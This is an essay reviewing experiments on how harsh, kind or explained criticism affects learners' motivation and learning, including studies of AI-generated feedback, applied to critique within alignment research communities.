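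An alignment critic could add a sentence that takes a few seconds to write, such as "I'm going into detail because I think you can fix this." That would be dishonest if the critic thinks the whole approach is a dead end, but they could say instead that they expect the learner to have better ideas. Either sentence would look odd above a verdict with no explanation, because a critic who says the learner can improve has an obvious reason to say what needs improving.

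### Written criticism

Fong and colleagues found that negative feedback in writing, on a screen or in a recording lowered people's motivation by almost half a standard deviation compared with neutral or no feedback, but negative feedback in person did not. This difference held up under both of their statistical methods. It surprised them, since criticism seems more embarrassing face to face, and they suggest that the critic's presence may show that the critic cares.

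Only eight of the 45 samples used written or recorded feedback, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. But if the result is right, alignment forums, where feedback is written, use the more discouraging medium. Face-to-face criticism can still be very discouraging, as when Turner lost enthusiasm after one conversation with Soares.

An MIT Media Lab experiment suggests that people put in more effort when they sense a human presence. The lab gave 148 people feedback from the same AI model on a creative coding exercise, but told some of them that a person had written it. Those who didn't believe this put in less time and effort than people who knew the feedback came from an AI. Results from AI feedback may therefore not carry over to a human critic, whose rudeness could hurt more and whose encouragement could matter more.

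All 78 studies in the meta-analysis took place in laboratories, and the researchers decided what feedback to give people regardless of how well they had done. None of the studies reported how expert the critic was or whether the critic and the recipient were close. The meta-analysis therefore can't show how a learner reacts when a well-known researcher dismisses months of their work.

### Learning

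*The Impact of Emotional Feedback and Elaborated Feedback of a Pedagogical Agent* (Lang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest experiment to vary tone and explanation separately. In it, 117 Chinese undergraduates answered ten statistics questions, and an animated teacher responded to each answer. The teacher told half the students only whether they were right, and gave the other half the correct answer, the formula and the steps as well. Within each half, he kept a neutral face with some students and reacted to the mood of others with remarks such as "I am sad to see you confused." Everyone then took a test of ten similar questions, with these average scores.

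| | Neutral teacher | Sympathetic teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| With an explanation | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The explanations raised scores by about 1.5 points out of ten, even though the students who got them had scored about one point lower than the others during practice. Sympathy didn't raise scores. Students who received it scored slightly lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

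Explanations raised students' motivation by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Sympathy raised it by about half as much, though that effect was only borderline significant. Sympathy also made students less confused. Lang and colleagues found no sign that sympathy worked better with an explanation than without one.

Sympathy wasn't most helpful when the teacher explained the answer, which suggests that learners don't generally need a kind tone before they can take in a reason. But the neutral teacher wasn't harsh, and students who learn equally well from a neutral critic and a warm one may still learn less from one who insults them. Most of the other experiments have the same limitation. In *Effects of Feedback Providers' Emotional Tone and Gender on Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and Mayer, 2025), students rated a positive instructor as more supportive than a neutral one and felt better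 themselves, but neither instructor was unkind.

### Kinder AI feedback with less in it

Recent experiments show that AI-written feedback can easily lose content when it is made kinder. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote six kinds of feedback on multiple-choice biology questions for 321 high school students in Japan. The plain version told students whether they were right and explained what they were missing, without revealing the answer. Another version was supposed to add praise and encouragement to the same content.

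After a wrong answer, 64% of students who got the plain version chose correctly on their next try, the highest rate of the six versions. The rate was significantly lower with the encouraging version. Furuhashi and colleagues found that more than half of the encouraging replies gave no concrete guidance about what to correct. Students were also less likely to rate the encouraging replies as trustworthy. Because the model had often left out guidance to make room for praise, the experiment doesn't show that praise itself did any harm. A human critic told only to be nicer could also leave out the guidance.

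Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, tested feedback that combined kindness with a delay in giving the answer. They gave 199 American college students 13 tasks about using words and pictures in teaching. Half got the answer and an explanation right after a mistake. The others first got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they kept struggling.

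Students who had to wait found the feedback more encouraging and more supportive of their independence, but it took more mental effort and they learned significantly less. When Cao and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that students who felt encouraged tended to do better, but those who had to submit many answers three or more times tended to do worse, which completely cancelled the benefit. These are correlations within the experiment, since nobody varied encouragement separately from the delay.

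The result is weak evidence against letting learners search for a flaw before a mentor explains it. The tasks were much shorter than an alignment project, and some students may have clicked through answers without thinking. But the students' favorable opinion of the delayed feedback did not reliably reflect how much they had learned from it.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), flattery made little difference to people's writing. People revised a draft after feedback from either an objective AI or one of several others, including two that flattered them to different degrees. Drafts improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the objective AI and by 0.24 with the most flattering one. After the researchers adjusted for first-draft quality, the difference in final quality was not significant. People who got objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to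 9 for the others. But a single revision is a weak test of learning, and the effect might be larger for someone who hears only flattery for a year.

### Blunt instructions and beginners

Experiments on computer tutors compare polite and direct wording and keep the content almost the same. A polite tutor might say "Let's convert the units of the first item", while a direct one says "Convert the units of the first item now." In an early study where a hidden person operated the tutor, students learned more from the polite version, especially if they said they preferred indirect feedback. A later attempt to reproduce the effect in real classrooms failed.

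The conflicting results led researchers to ask who benefits from politeness. *Polite web-based intelligent tutors* compares laboratories with classrooms, and students who know little about a subject with those who know more. Who benefits matters for alignment because most people who receive blunt verdicts are beginners. The evidence is too mixed to show that polite wording would teach them more, and the brisk orders it was compared with are much milder than "This is hopeless."

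The evidence about explanations is more consistent. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations given alongside the correct answer helped students most when they had little prior knowledge or low grades. Experts can often work out a reason that a critic leaves out, so they lose less without it.

### Asking questions and trying again

Harsh criticism might affect what people do next more than what they learn from one reply. In *The emotional and motivational costs of poorly delivered academic feedback*, Akolgo, Robiullah and Ramirez (2025) asked 148 undergraduates to imagine an email from a professor about an assignment. The email was either respectful or disrespectful, and either clear or disorganized.

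Students were less willing to take part in class after the disrespectful email (2.67 on a four-point scale) than after the respectful one (3.35). Clarity raised the score from 3.09 to 3.59 when the email was respectful and made no detectable difference when it was disrespectful. The experiment was designed to vary tone and clarity separately, but the content changed along with the tone, so these results don't show that harshness makes people ignore useful content. The respectful email included advice and recognized the student's effort. The disrespectful one pointed out mistakes without any constructive advice, so a clearer layout couldn't help much.

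The students also wrote replies to the imaginary professor. Those who got the disrespectful email asked for clarification about as often as the others, which is slight evidence against the idea that harshness stops questions. However, writing privately to a professor who will grade your next assignment is very different from replying publicly to a stranger. The students had a strong reason to stay on good terms, and most were polite whichever email they had received.

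Disrespect made students less likely to say they would resubmit an assignment worth very few points, but not one worth a lot. An alignment proposal on a forum is more like the low-stakes assignment, because nobody makes the author post an improved version. If the pattern holds there, harshness would do most of its damage to voluntary work.

Many students who got the disrespectful email still planned to work harder, but some of their reasons were discouraging. One student would try to learn "what they require of me, rather than what is necessarily right", and would be less willing to join discussions. This is close to deference, but a mentor could easily mistake it for progress, because they would see only that the student's work had become more acceptable.

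Akolgo and colleagues also found that students rated the disrespectful professor much lower on a scale that included trust in the professor's expertise. Observers in Amabile's experiments, however, judged negative reviewers smarter. The two studies differ in many ways, but perhaps a harsh critic can impress the audience while losing the trust of the person who needs the advice.

In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), participants who had received critical reviews of their writing described what affected their motivation to revise it. They mentioned tone less often than wanting to learn (five mentions versus 17). Participants who followed the advice often called it specific, honest or fair. These are self-reports, though, and the MIT Media Lab experiment found that what people say helps them is not always what changes their behavior.

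Outside the laboratory, tone and reasons tend to change together. The AI system that prompted ICLR's reviewers to explain vague comments also affected their tone. One reviewer told Chen and colleagues that "at least it asked me to be polite", while others said that it made their suggestions more specific. Friendlier reviews may partly explain why authors wrote longer replies in that trial, so the trial doesn't show that better reasons caused the whole increase.

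### Leaving

The evidence on whether harshness makes people quit a subject is even weaker, because none of the experiments above followed people for long enough to see who quit. Willingness to take part in an imaginary class is a poor measure of this, since a student can dislike a professor and still finish the degree.

The closest evidence comes from workplaces. *When Feedback Crosses the Line* (Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues, 2026) reports research with 402 full-time employees in the United States that links destructive criticism to lasting emotional damage, worse performance and higher turnover. But its definition of destructive criticism includes judgement without guidance as well as dismissiveness, attacks on character and public shaming, so the result can't separate the effects of rudeness from those of missing guidance.
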